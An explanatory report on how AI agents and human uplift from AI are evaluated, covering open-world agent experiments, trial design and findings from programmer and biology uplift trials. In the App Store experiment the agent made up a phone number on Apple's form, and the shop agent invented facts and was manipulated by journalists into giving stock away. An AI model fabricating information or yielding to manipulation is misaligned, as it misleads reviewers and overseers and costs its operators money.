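Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate what agents can do, for two reasons. First, developers can train agents towards the test wherever a task is precise enough for software to check, and some platforms that host benchmarks also serve as training platforms. Second, benchmarks leave out much of the mess of real work.

They also give three reasons why benchmarks can understate capability:

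- Benchmark tasks have to be cheap. If each of METR's roughly 1,000 runs per model cost $1,000, as the app experiment described below did, measuring one model would cost $1 million.
- Benchmarks usually report average performance, but someone looking for early warning of a new ability wants to know the best an agent can do with ample resources.
- A capable agent may fail because of an incidental obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors). People can't clear such obstacles by hand across hundreds of tasks.

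The point about cost is the hardest for benchmark makers to address. The point about averages is weaker, since a benchmark can also report how often the best of several attempts succeeds. The training argument shows that scores could be inflated, but not by how much. One of these problems can also raise a score while another lowers it, and the score alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

### Publishing an app

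Kapoor and colleagues set up CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run open-world evaluations regularly. In the first, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The researchers were less interested in the programming than in the other steps, which included security certificates, a public privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review. The agent would succeed if Apple published the app. The researchers also counted how often it needed human help.

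The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw harness. It had a virtual Mac and its own Apple, GitHub and Gmail accounts, which took about eight hours of human work to set up. The researchers did two trial runs that stopped before submission. They told the agent that this was an evaluation and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it, though it could hand obstacles such as CAPTCHAs to a human.

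The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or technical faults. For example, Apple blocks software from approving its two-factor login prompts, and OpenClaw crashed once. The fifth time was due to the agent's own error. It couldn't find login details the researchers had already given it, so it asked for help, then found a stored access key and carried on.

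The agent's second error was making up a phone number when Apple's form asked for one. The researchers found this only later, in the logs, and think their warning about unnecessary requests may have encouraged it. Apple's reviewers missed the false number and approved an app with a sound switch that does nothing and a store screenshot with visible formatting errors, so publication is weak evidence of quality.

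The run cost about $1,000, but development and submission accounted for only $25. Nearly all the rest went toward checking whether Apple had replied, at first every five minutes. Partway through, without any prompting, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost about $8,400.

The $25 is the more relevant figure for a spammer who wants to submit thousands of apps, since the set-up needs doing only once and the checking could be much less frequent. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before they published. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent could have dealt with a rejection, because Apple's reviewers raised no objections.

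### A shop and a compiler

Two earlier projects differ mainly in how clearly the agent could tell whether it was succeeding. In Project Vend, which began in June 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude agent run a small shop in Anthropic's office, managing stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. According to the essay version of Kapoor and colleagues' paper, the agent lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, invented facts and excessive discounts. A second phase with newer models did better, and Anthropic reported a profit each week. But Wall Street Journal staff who set out to manipulate the agent got it to give everything away.

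In February 2026 Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler, which turns C code into instructions a computer can run. The project cost about $20,000. The agents worked in a closed environment and could run standard test suites to find their mistakes. The finished compiler passed a large share of those tests and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. But users who installed it as supplied reported that it failed on "hello world", typically a beginner's first program.

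The shop had no test suite, and some of its customers were trying to cheat it. A weekly profit is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would cope with a determined fraudster, which matters to any firm whose agent can make payments. The compiler is strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-specified problem, but much weaker evidence that they produce software people can rely on. Kapoor and colleagues think reactions to the compiler were so divided partly because the project hadn't specified which of these two abilities it was measuring.

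### Open-ended research

CRUX's tests of AI research, published in August 2026, had no automatic check of success either. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike the data it normally handles. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the papers' authors graded what the agents wrote. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

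The usual alternative is to send AI-written papers to a conference for blind review, but reviewers' decisions are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, with $3,000 to spend on the model, a separate computing budget, and web access. The original limit was five days, but the researchers added a sixth after both agents submitted drafts and rated their own work below the standard for acceptance. The researchers also fixed a fault in OpenClaw and asked the agents to rewrite their papers more clearly.

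The authors rejected both papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with human help only for logistics. This surprised the project's collaborators. Before seeing any results, nine of eleven had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and resembled the authors' own early approaches. The trouble came when those ideas met difficulties:

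- The agents dropped promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five.
- They didn't start again when an approach failed. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no method of that kind could work.
- They responded to criticism with caveats. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the authors later made, but the agents narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.
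- They managed their resources badly, and both left more than half of their model budget unspent.
- They lost track of instructions, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

The researchers found no sign that the agents had faked results to make a paper more appealing. They then gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness. It used more realistic data but also failed to make a novel contribution. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

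In a comment on Kapoor and Narayanan's essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a reader objected that the harness may be as much to blame as the model for failures such as poor budgeting. Similar failures in the Codex run, which used a different model and harness, partly answer this objection. But because both changed at once, the run can't show how much each contributed.

The authors also knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. This may have made them harsher, though a modest bias wouldn't explain scores as low as 1 and 2. A bigger problem is that no human researcher attempted the same questions in six days, while the authors had spent months on their own work. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the reviewers objected to the choice of data and the reasoning, not the amount of work, and that the Opus agents didn't use the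 resources they had. This is good evidence of poor judgement, but a human attempt would show how much of the shortfall was due to the deadline.

Several members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this view could have affected how they designed the tests and interpreted the logs. The tests also used models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since surpassed.

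### METR's judgement tasks

More recent evidence comes from METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the update's tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

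Neither task has the live setting of the App Store experiment, but both depend on human judgement in a similar way. METR's staff are well placed to judge whether a design would help them, though other evaluators might want different things. Finding no useful designs is also stronger evidence when more designs have been judged. If none out of ten were useful, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, compared with about 3% if none out of a hundred were.

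Philosophical arguments have no answer key, so a test of how well a model grades them has to use people's judgements as the standard. A low score could mean that the model misses flaws people notice, or that it notices the same flaws but weighs them differently. Missing flaws would be the clearer weakness.

These results are consistent with those of the shadow evaluations, in which agents ran experiments well but were poor at deciding which ones were worth doing. Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

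### What one run can show

A single success proves that a task is possible under the conditions of the run, but it is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed. An agent with a 5% success rate would still publish its app on the first attempt one time in twenty, so one success is compatible with any rate from about 5% to 100%. Similarly, one failure is compatible with any rate from zero to about 95%. To show with the usual 95% confidence that the rate is at least 90%, an evaluator would need 29 successes in a row, which would cost $29,000 at $1,000 per run.

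The decision determines which of these matters. Apple has reason to prepare for automated submissions even if only one attempt in ten works, because a spammer can keep trying. The joinery owner needs the agent to get the books right the first time, so one good reconstruction at another firm isn't enough.

Logs can support better predictions than a count of successes. CRUX's research tests consisted of five runs, including two pilots with less reasoning, and none produced a publishable paper. Even if the runs were independent, that result would be consistent with a success rate of up to 45%. But the logs show agents repeatedly abandoning ideas on little evidence and failing to start again, which is a better reason to expect more failures on similar questions. Logs can also reveal that a success depended on luck. If the agent rebuilt the joinery's books correctly but guessed the amount of a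 missing bill, the owner should expect mistakes next time.

### Objections and replies

People are more likely to publish a striking success than a dull failure. If twenty teams each try a task once, and agents succeed at it 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one team succeeds, and that may be the only result anyone hears about. Regular projects such as CRUX reduce this problem if they publish whatever they find, as CRUX did with its agents' failures at research. But CRUX's researchers still choose the tasks, so nobody can infer from its results what share of all long tasks agents can do.

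Open-world evaluations aren't standardised. Teams use different tasks, tools and rules, and even the same task changes over time. For example, an agent that tries to publish an app next year may find CRUX's logs online. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, arguing that standardisation is part of what separates benchmarks from real work. They also accept that open-world evaluations can't properly rank models, because results may vary more between runs of one agent than between two agents. A buyer choosing between vendors therefore still needs a benchmark.

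**Human help can hide failure.** Kapoor and colleagues reply that help lets evaluators see past incidental obstacles, and that a full record of the help lets readers judge its effect. This works when the obstacle is clearly separate from the ability under test. If the owner enters a login code for the agent, that help has no bearing on its bookkeeping. But if the accountant asks whether the agent has checked the customer deposits, the accountant has done part of the job. The extra day in the research tests is a less clear case, because it gave the agents a better chance but also hid the effects of their poor planning.

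**Logs are hard to read in full.** They can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and researchers may be more likely to notice failures they expect than ones they don't. Publishing the logs lets people with different expectations check them.

### What to report

Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every published open-world evaluation they surveyed lacked a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human help, public logs, or an account of cost alongside capability. For the joinery's reconstruction, a good report would cover these points:

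- **Success criteria, fixed before the run.** The owner might require every bank entry to have a matching record and every missing bill to come from a supplier and not from a guess. The evaluator should also say in advance how many runs there will be, and report all of them.
- **The help allowed.** The report should list each intervention with its time, its reason and what the person did, including help that the evaluator considers incidental.
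- **Trial runs.** The evaluator can use a copy of an earlier year's books to find faults in the set-up, and should report what changed as a result. These runs shouldn't send emails to real suppliers.
- **Full logs.** The joinery can't publish its customers' details, but it can give an independent accountant the complete record. During the run, a second agent should watch for invented figures and unwanted emails, since reading the logs afterwards is too late to stop them.
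- **Costs.** The report should separate the agent's work from set-up, waiting and human time. In the app experiment, the $1,000 total would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know what a second app would cost.

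## Designing a trial of whether AI helps people

Benchmarks and open-world evaluations measure what an agent does largely by itself. To test the vendor's claim that its agent helps bookkeepers work better, an evaluator needs a fair comparison of bookkeepers working with and without it. The aim is to estimate uplift, the average difference between what people achieve with AI and what the same people would achieve without it.

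### What a trial estimates

Statisticians describe this difference with potential outcomes. Each bookkeeper has two: Y(1), the result with the agent, and Y(0), the result without it. Then

uplift = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)]

If the result is the number of minutes needed to close March, a negative uplift is a saving. Four bookkeepers might have these potential outcomes:

| Bookkeeper | Minutes without the agent | Minutes with the agent | Saving |
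|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 300 | 280 | 20 |
| Ben | 240 | 200 | 40 |
| Cara | 420 | 380 | 40 |
| Dev | 360 | 340 | 20 |
| Average | 330 | 300 | 30 |

No evaluator can fill in this table for real people, because each person can close a given month for the first time only once, either with the agent or without it. If people choose whether to use the agent, the estimate of time saved can be far off. For example, if Ana and Ben, the two fastest, choose to use it, they average 240 minutes, while Cara and Dev average 390 without it. The agent then appears to save 150 minutes, five times the true figure.

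Random assignment removes this bias. There are six ways to give the agent to two of the four, and the results range from a saving of 150 minutes to a loss of 90, but they average to a saving of exactly 30 minutes. A single trial this small could still be far off, so trials need many participants.

The method rests on three assumptions:

- Chance alone decides who gets the agent, and people don't drop out for reasons connected with their group.
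- One person's assignment doesn't affect another person's result.
- Having the agent means the same thing for everyone who gets it.

### Uplift, the AI's own score and people's opinions

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Comparing the last two shows whether people make the AI's results worse. Suppose bookkeepers get 60% of closes right alone, the agent gets 80% right alone, and bookkeepers using the agent get 75% right. The uplift is 15 percentage points, but the agent does 5 points better without the bookkeepers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that models working alone often beat novices who were using them.

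Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio, which here is 75/60, or 1.25. They argue that ratios allow comparison across very different tasks. Ratios work for success rates, although a rise from 1% to 5% looks bigger than one from 40% to 80%. They don't work for marks on an arbitrary scale, because the ratio depends on where the scale starts. A rise from 4 to 6 on a scale of 1 to 10 is a ratio of 1.5, but if the scale ran from 0 to 9, the same marks would be 3 and 5, a ratio of 1.67. Reporting the results for each group lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

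Whether people believe AI helped them is a separate outcome from whether it did. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, about half with language models and half with only the internet. Between weeks two and eight, the people with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped. A survey could therefore give opposite results depending on who took it and when.

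### The outcome

Paskov and colleagues interviewed sixteen practitioners, who described nine kinds of difficulty in running these trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 recommendations, many of which address these difficulties.

One step is to choose a single primary outcome in advance, along with the smallest effect that would matter in practice. A trial with 12 outcomes and four subgroups allows 48 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, two or three will look significant by chance, on average, even if AI has no effect. In a trial with bookkeepers, the time they take to finish would be a poor outcome on its own, because someone who accepts the agent's figures without reading them will finish early. A better outcome is the time until the books pass an accountant's check.

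Practitioners worried most about whether their tasks were realistic. They suggested asking experts before the trial how well the tasks represent the real work, and measuring success on parts of each task as well as the whole. Measuring parts also helps when the tasks turn out to be too easy or too hard. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers without AI mostly completed the procedure, which left little room for AI to help. Hong and colleagues' tasks were harder than expected, and about 7% of the control group completed the core tasks instead of the predicted 19% or so.

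### The comparison condition

In the studies that practitioners described, control groups had anything from basic web search to help from human experts. One practitioner pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants, so an assistant's measured effect depends on whether the control group keeps autocomplete. If the joinery's accounting program already matches payments automatically, the control group should have that feature too, because otherwise the agent's measured effect will include the benefit of automatic matching.

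Practitioners recommend stating exactly which tool or way of working the AI replaces. The 2026 guidelines add that both groups should use the same interface, with the AI features switched off for the control group. For example, if only the AI group's screen shows each bill beside the matching bank entry, the trial measures the effect of the layout as well as that of the agent.

### Participants and their training

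Researchers often can't recruit the people they most want to study. They can't enrol real attackers in a trial of misuse, and one practitioner used law students because lawyers' time was too expensive. The guidelines recommend defining the population by both skill in the field and experience with AI, and measuring both before assignment. In trials with fewer than 500 people, researchers should then randomize within groups of similar participants. In a trial of bookkeepers, for example, this prevents most of the experienced ones from ending up in the same arm by chance.

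A complete novice may gain little from an AI tool that they would find very useful six months later, so practitioners suggest measuring participants' experience with AI, selecting for it or providing training. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using language models before assigning them to groups, so the training couldn't explain a difference between the groups.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, instead gave a short tutorial only to the AI group. In their trial, 1,174 adults in Argentina answered a boss's email about a business problem. The tutorial used an unrelated exercise, so it probably taught little about the task. With more substantial training, this design would measure the combined effect of AI and training. That may be what an employer wants to know if it plans to train its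 staff anyway, but the report needs to make clear that the result includes the effect of training.

Training doesn't guarantee skilled use. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model identify what had gone wrong. METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run the trial, notes that such a result depends on both what the model can do and how well people use it.

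### The unit of randomization

If two bookkeepers share an office and only one has the agent, the other may copy a template the agent wrote. Practitioners call this a spillover, and it breaks the assumption that one person's assignment doesn't affect another's result. They suggest keeping the groups apart, as Hong and colleagues did by putting theirs in separate rooms.

The guidelines recommend randomizing whole offices when people work closely together. This takes more participants, because colleagues tend to get similar results. With five bookkeepers per office and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the design-effect formula raises the number needed by a factor of 1.4. A trial that needed 174 independent people per group would instead need about 244 people per group, or 49 offices.

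A trial can also have each person work with AI on some tasks and without it on others, as Zhang and colleagues did with ten of their participants. This compares each person with themselves, so differences in general ability between people don't distort the result. But people may learn something from the AI that helps them on the tasks they do without it.

### Control-group leakage

Keeping AI from a control group is harder than withholding an experimental drug. Suppose the agent saves 30 minutes, everyone assigned the agent uses it, and 20% of the control group secretly uses AI that helps just as much. The control group's average time then falls by 20% of 30 minutes, or 6 minutes, so the measured saving is only 24 minutes.

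People who have AI may also leave it unused. In general, if AI has the same average effect on everyone who uses it,

measured effect = true effect × (share of AI group using AI − share of control group using AI)

Cruces and colleagues found that 84% of their AI group used the assistant, and estimated that 13% of the control group used AI against the rules. At those rates, if using AI saved a person 30 minutes, the average difference between the groups would be only about 21 minutes.

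The researchers looked for rule-breaking by recording when participants left the experiment's web page and saving their drafts every minute. Direct evidence, such as leftover chatbot formatting, identified 6% of the control group as rule-breakers. Another 7% had left the page and had sudden jumps in word count like those of people using the assistant. These figures are estimates, because a fast writer who pasted in their own notes could be wrongly counted, and someone could copy an answer from a phone by hand without leaving the page.

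Practitioners suggest lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI sites, and offering an amnesty at the end so that people can admit to breaking the rules. Hong and colleagues blocked AI on the devices they supplied, and 4 of the 76 people in the control group later reported occasional use. Zhang and colleagues paid most of the people doing written tasks by the hour, with no bonus for good answers, which gave them little reason to cheat but may also have given them less reason to try hard.

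Some practitioners remove rule-breakers from the data, but this can introduce a new bias. If the slowest bookkeepers are the ones who cheat, removing them leaves an unusually fast control group and makes the agent look less useful. The 2026 guidelines recommend an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone by the group they were assigned to. Researchers can also estimate the effect on people whose use of AI followed their assignment. In the first example, dividing 24 minutes by 0.8 recovers the true 30.

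Cruces and colleagues call their intention-to-treat estimates conservative because leakage makes them too small. Underestimating the effect doesn't undermine a finding that AI helps, but it is dangerous when a developer runs a trial to show that a model doesn't help people cause harm, because the model could look safer than it is.

### A fixed model version

Developers can change a model during a trial without telling anyone. One practitioner noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests, though its name had not changed, and the practitioner could no longer access the earlier version. Paskov and colleagues consider this the only one of the nine difficulties for which earlier trials in other fields offer little or no precedent.

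If the AI product changes for the whole AI group at once during the trial, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If the change reaches some people earlier than others, members of the AI group no longer receive the same treatment. The remedy in both the interviews and the guidelines is to record the version and keep it the same for the whole trial, which requires the developer's cooperation.

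Hong and colleagues added new models as they came out because they wanted to give people the best available. This is closer to real use, but nobody can attribute the result to one model. The joinery's vendor is selling a specific product, so its trial should use one version throughout.

### Blinded graders and a registered analysis

Participants know whether they have AI, and this alone can change how they work. People with a new tool may try harder out of excitement, and people without it may lose heart or try to prove they don't need it. Researchers can still keep graders from knowing who had AI. The guidelines recommend removing identifying details, shuffling the work, and measuring how often graders agree. Hong and colleagues had two couriers collect samples under code names and mix the groups' samples before anyone assessed them.

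Blinding graders works better for cell samples than for text, because graders may recognise a chatbot's style. Cruces and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to grade answers that people had written with another OpenAI model, which it may have favoured. They also tried models from Anthropic and Google as graders, and had two students mark a tenth of the answers by hand without knowing which group each came from. The students' marks corresponded closely to GPT-5-mini's.

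Researchers should also register their plan before collecting data, stating the primary outcome, the rules for excluding people and the main calculation. Otherwise they can try several analyses and report the most striking result. Plans sometimes have to change. After their trial, Hong and colleagues lowered the success threshold for one task because the original was impractical with the materials they had supplied. They did this before learning which participants had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen the threshold to favour one group.

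### How many participants

The studies that practitioners discussed had a median of 110 participants. To work out what a trial of that size can detect, the evaluator expresses effects in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much people vary. If the time bookkeepers take to close the books has a standard deviation of 100 minutes, a 30-minute saving is an effect of 0.3 standard deviations.

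For two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting an effect d at the usual 5% threshold requires

participants per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d², or about 15.7 / d²

With 55 people per group, the smallest effect the trial can detect this reliably is √(15.7/55), or about 0.53 standard deviations, which is a saving of 53 minutes. Detecting the 30-minute saving takes about 174 people per group, or about 273 if leakage shrinks the saving to 24 minutes.

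Small trials also exaggerate the effects they find. With 55 people per group, a result is statistically significant only if the measured effect is at least about 0.37. If the true effect is 0.3, the trial has about a 35% chance of detecting it, and every significant result in the right direction overstates the true effect by about a quarter or more.

The 2026 guidelines set a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims, to avoid building a young field on false findings. Detecting an effect of 0.3 then takes about 296 people per group. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the 5% threshold but want a 95% chance of detecting a real effect, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than a false alarm. This takes about 289 people per group. Meeting both standards takes about 440, so researchers with limited money have to decide which error would do more damage. The vendor's customers mainly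 need protection from false claims that the agent helps.

Trials need to be even larger when few people achieve the outcome being measured. So few participants completed the core tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### What a null result leaves open

If the vendor's trial had 55 bookkeepers per group and measured no saving, the margin of error would be about 37 minutes each way, so the agent might still save or waste half an hour. To conclude that the agent makes no important difference, the evaluator should set a limit in advance, such as 15 minutes, and show that the plausible effects all fall within it. Statisticians call this equivalence testing.

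Even a precise null result applies only to the task in the trial. Practitioners explained that a misuse study has to restrict participants to one route because a real attacker has more routes than a study can test. Similarly, the agent might save no time matching payments, which the accounting program already does well, but save hours finding an old error.

A trial that tests only one route to a goal can miss how much AI helps people who are free to choose their route. Suppose AI is useless on nine routes and decisive on the tenth. A trial of one route picked at random has a 90% chance of finding no benefit, but people who can choose can take the tenth. Averaging the results over all ten routes would also understate the danger.

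METR acknowledges that the biology trial directly tested only whether AI let novices do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. Helping a team of experts design something new is a different route to harm, and it is harder to study because experts are hard to recruit and new designs are hard to score. METR's account still treats the trial as evidence about other threats, because models' scores in different fields tend to rise together. That correlation is some evidence about what models know, but the obstacles people face can differ greatly between routes.

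### Why results age

The guidelines suggest stating a result together with the population, the AI, the comparison and the period. For example, the vendor might report that, in a one-day trial of 348 experienced bookkeepers in November 2026, access to version 2 of its agent cut the time to close one month's books by 30 minutes (95% interval 9 to 51) compared with the accounting program's own matching feature.

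Each part of that statement can go out of date. The vendor may release version 3, bookkeepers may learn to use the agent better, and the accounting program may improve. Better standard tools can shrink the uplift even as people achieve more. Suppose bookkeepers once got 40% of closes right without AI and 60% with it, an uplift of 20 points. If ordinary software later brings them to 65% and a new agent brings them to 75%, the uplift is only 10 points. A series of small uplifts can therefore hide a large rise in what people can do, which one practitioner compared to the frog in slowly heated water. Researchers can guard against this by also reporting results against a fixed early baseline.

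Repeating a trial takes new participants and a lot of money. The biology trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year and using benchmarks in between. It adds that testing another model costs relatively little once researchers have recruited the participants.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to fit a formula that predicts a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running a new trial only when the prediction crosses a danger threshold. This would be much faster than running a trial for every model, but fitting the formula takes many comparable trials, and few exist. The formula would also become less accurate over time, because as people get better at using AI, they may get more help from a model with the same scores.

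## What trials of AI assistance have found

Three of the best-documented trials of AI assistance tested programmers, novices in a biology laboratory, and members of the public with a medical problem. In all three, AI helped people less than the models' test scores suggested. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are better evidence of the stages at which people fail to benefit from AI than of how much current AI helps.

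### Experienced programmers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they chose their own tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

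Over 246 tasks averaging two hours each, the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% cut and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

METR's trial fixed the tasks before randomly assigning whether programmers could use AI, which made a large difference to the conclusion. Some earlier studies had measured productivity by lines of code, which AI can increase without getting more work done. In METR's trial, programmers wrote 47% more lines per hour of predicted work when they could use AI, so a study that counted lines might have reported a large gain from the same tasks.

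The 19% figure is adjusted for task difficulty. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI happened to be slightly harder. The researchers used the programmers' own predictions to correct for this.

They also looked for causes in screen recordings, interviews and surveys. Of 21 possible factors, they found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown:

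- The programmers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help.
- They already knew their projects very well.
- The projects were large, with 1.1 million lines of code on average.
- The AI was unreliable, and programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects.

Becker and colleagues call this analysis speculative, because the trial was too small to test each factor properly.

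Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before, so the slowdown may have come from learning a new tool. Becker and colleagues report, however, that programmers with previous experience slowed down by a similar amount, and that they saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. With 16 people, these comparisons can rule out only a large learning effect.

A broader criticism is that the result is weak evidence about other programmers. The researchers agree, and say that AI could still greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. According to METR's essay on how it presented the findings, it considered leaving the slowdown out of the headline and emphasising the programmers' misjudgement instead, because the evidence for that was stronger. The confidence interval for the slowdown comes within two percentage points of zero but is far from the 20% saving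 the programmers thought they had made. METR kept the slowdown in the headline because it was a real, measured effect.

Nobody has established why the programmers misjudged AI's help. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told IBM's Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study doesn't fully explain the error. The programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they couldn't compare the two times for the same task. Some also found work with AI less tiring, and may have taken that to mean they were working faster.

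### The follow-up that programmers avoided

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, after programmers had started using coding agents. It had 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these changes in completion time:

| Group | Change with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
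| Follow-up, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both follow-up intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes that AI saved time. The change between the trials is harder to attribute to chance. The difference between +19% and −18% would be about 2.3 standard errors if the samples were independent. However, the returning programmers were in both trials, so the samples weren't quite independent, and the set-up had also changed.

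METR considers the new estimates unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More programmers refused to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. The first trial paid $150 an hour, and METR thinks the lower rate made the problem worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

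Withholding such tasks can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of six tasks and eight hours on each of the other four, or 38% of the total time. If the programmer withholds the four tasks with the larger savings, the trial measures a saving of only 10%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that enter the trial.

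Some participants also failed to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the tasks that took longest, work without AI would look faster than it was.

**Working with several agents at once** made time hard to measure. If a programmer spends an hour on one task while an agent works on another, and records an hour for each, the records total two hours when only one has passed. If the programmer instead records only the minutes spent instructing the agent and checking its work for the second task, the total is much lower.

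METR thinks AI was probably saving programmers more time by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the published data and found a time saving of 6% overall, with 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour and 5% on the rest. The overall estimate rose to 20% when TFD assumed that half the tasks and programmers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those that gained most in the data.

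TFD uses assumptions that favour a large saving and doesn't present the 20% as a best guess. That figure isn't an upper limit either. The programmers withheld some tasks because AI helped so much with them, so the tasks they submitted may be a poor guide to the missing ones.

METR is considering several new designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept work without AI. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop participants from withholding tasks, though the tasks would be less like their own work. Assigning each person to use AI for everything or nothing would also remove the choice of tasks, but it would require more participants and might drive away even more of the keenest AI users. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds automated analysis of agents' transcripts as another approach.

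A trial of the joinery vendor's agent could avoid part of this problem, because bookkeepers wouldn't choose the tasks. If each bookkeeper must close the books for every month from January to June, and the evaluator randomly picks the months for which they may use the agent, they can't leave a difficult month out of the trial. Bookkeepers who already depend on AI might still refuse to join.

### What people say about their own productivity

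In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. ClawdBytes (2026) reports that the median respondent thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. They put the factor at about 1.3 for March 2025 and expected it to reach 2.5 by March 2027.

The survey's figure for March 2025 is a reason for caution. METR's first trial was under way that month, and its programmers felt that AI had cut their time by 20%, which would make them 1.25 times as fast. The survey's estimate is close to that, but METR measured a slowdown. The trial doesn't prove the survey's respondents wrong, because the two groups did different work and value isn't the same as speed, but it does show that people can sincerely report a gain of this size when there is none.

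Respondents also reported a larger change in speed than in value, with a median speedup of three times. Both estimates could be accurate. A programmer might use AI to build a set of charts in one hour instead of three, but the charts may be worth so little that nobody would have built them without AI.

### Novices in the laboratory

Whether AI lets beginners do practical biology matters for both safety and science. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 77 people with little laboratory experience could use leading mid-2025 models and the internet, while another 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Participants attempted five tasks. Three of these formed the core of a process for producing a virus, and the main outcome was whether a participant succeeded at all three.

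Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. This is evidence against a very large benefit, such as a fivefold increase, but it is consistent with either a moderate benefit or none.

The secondary findings mostly favour AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

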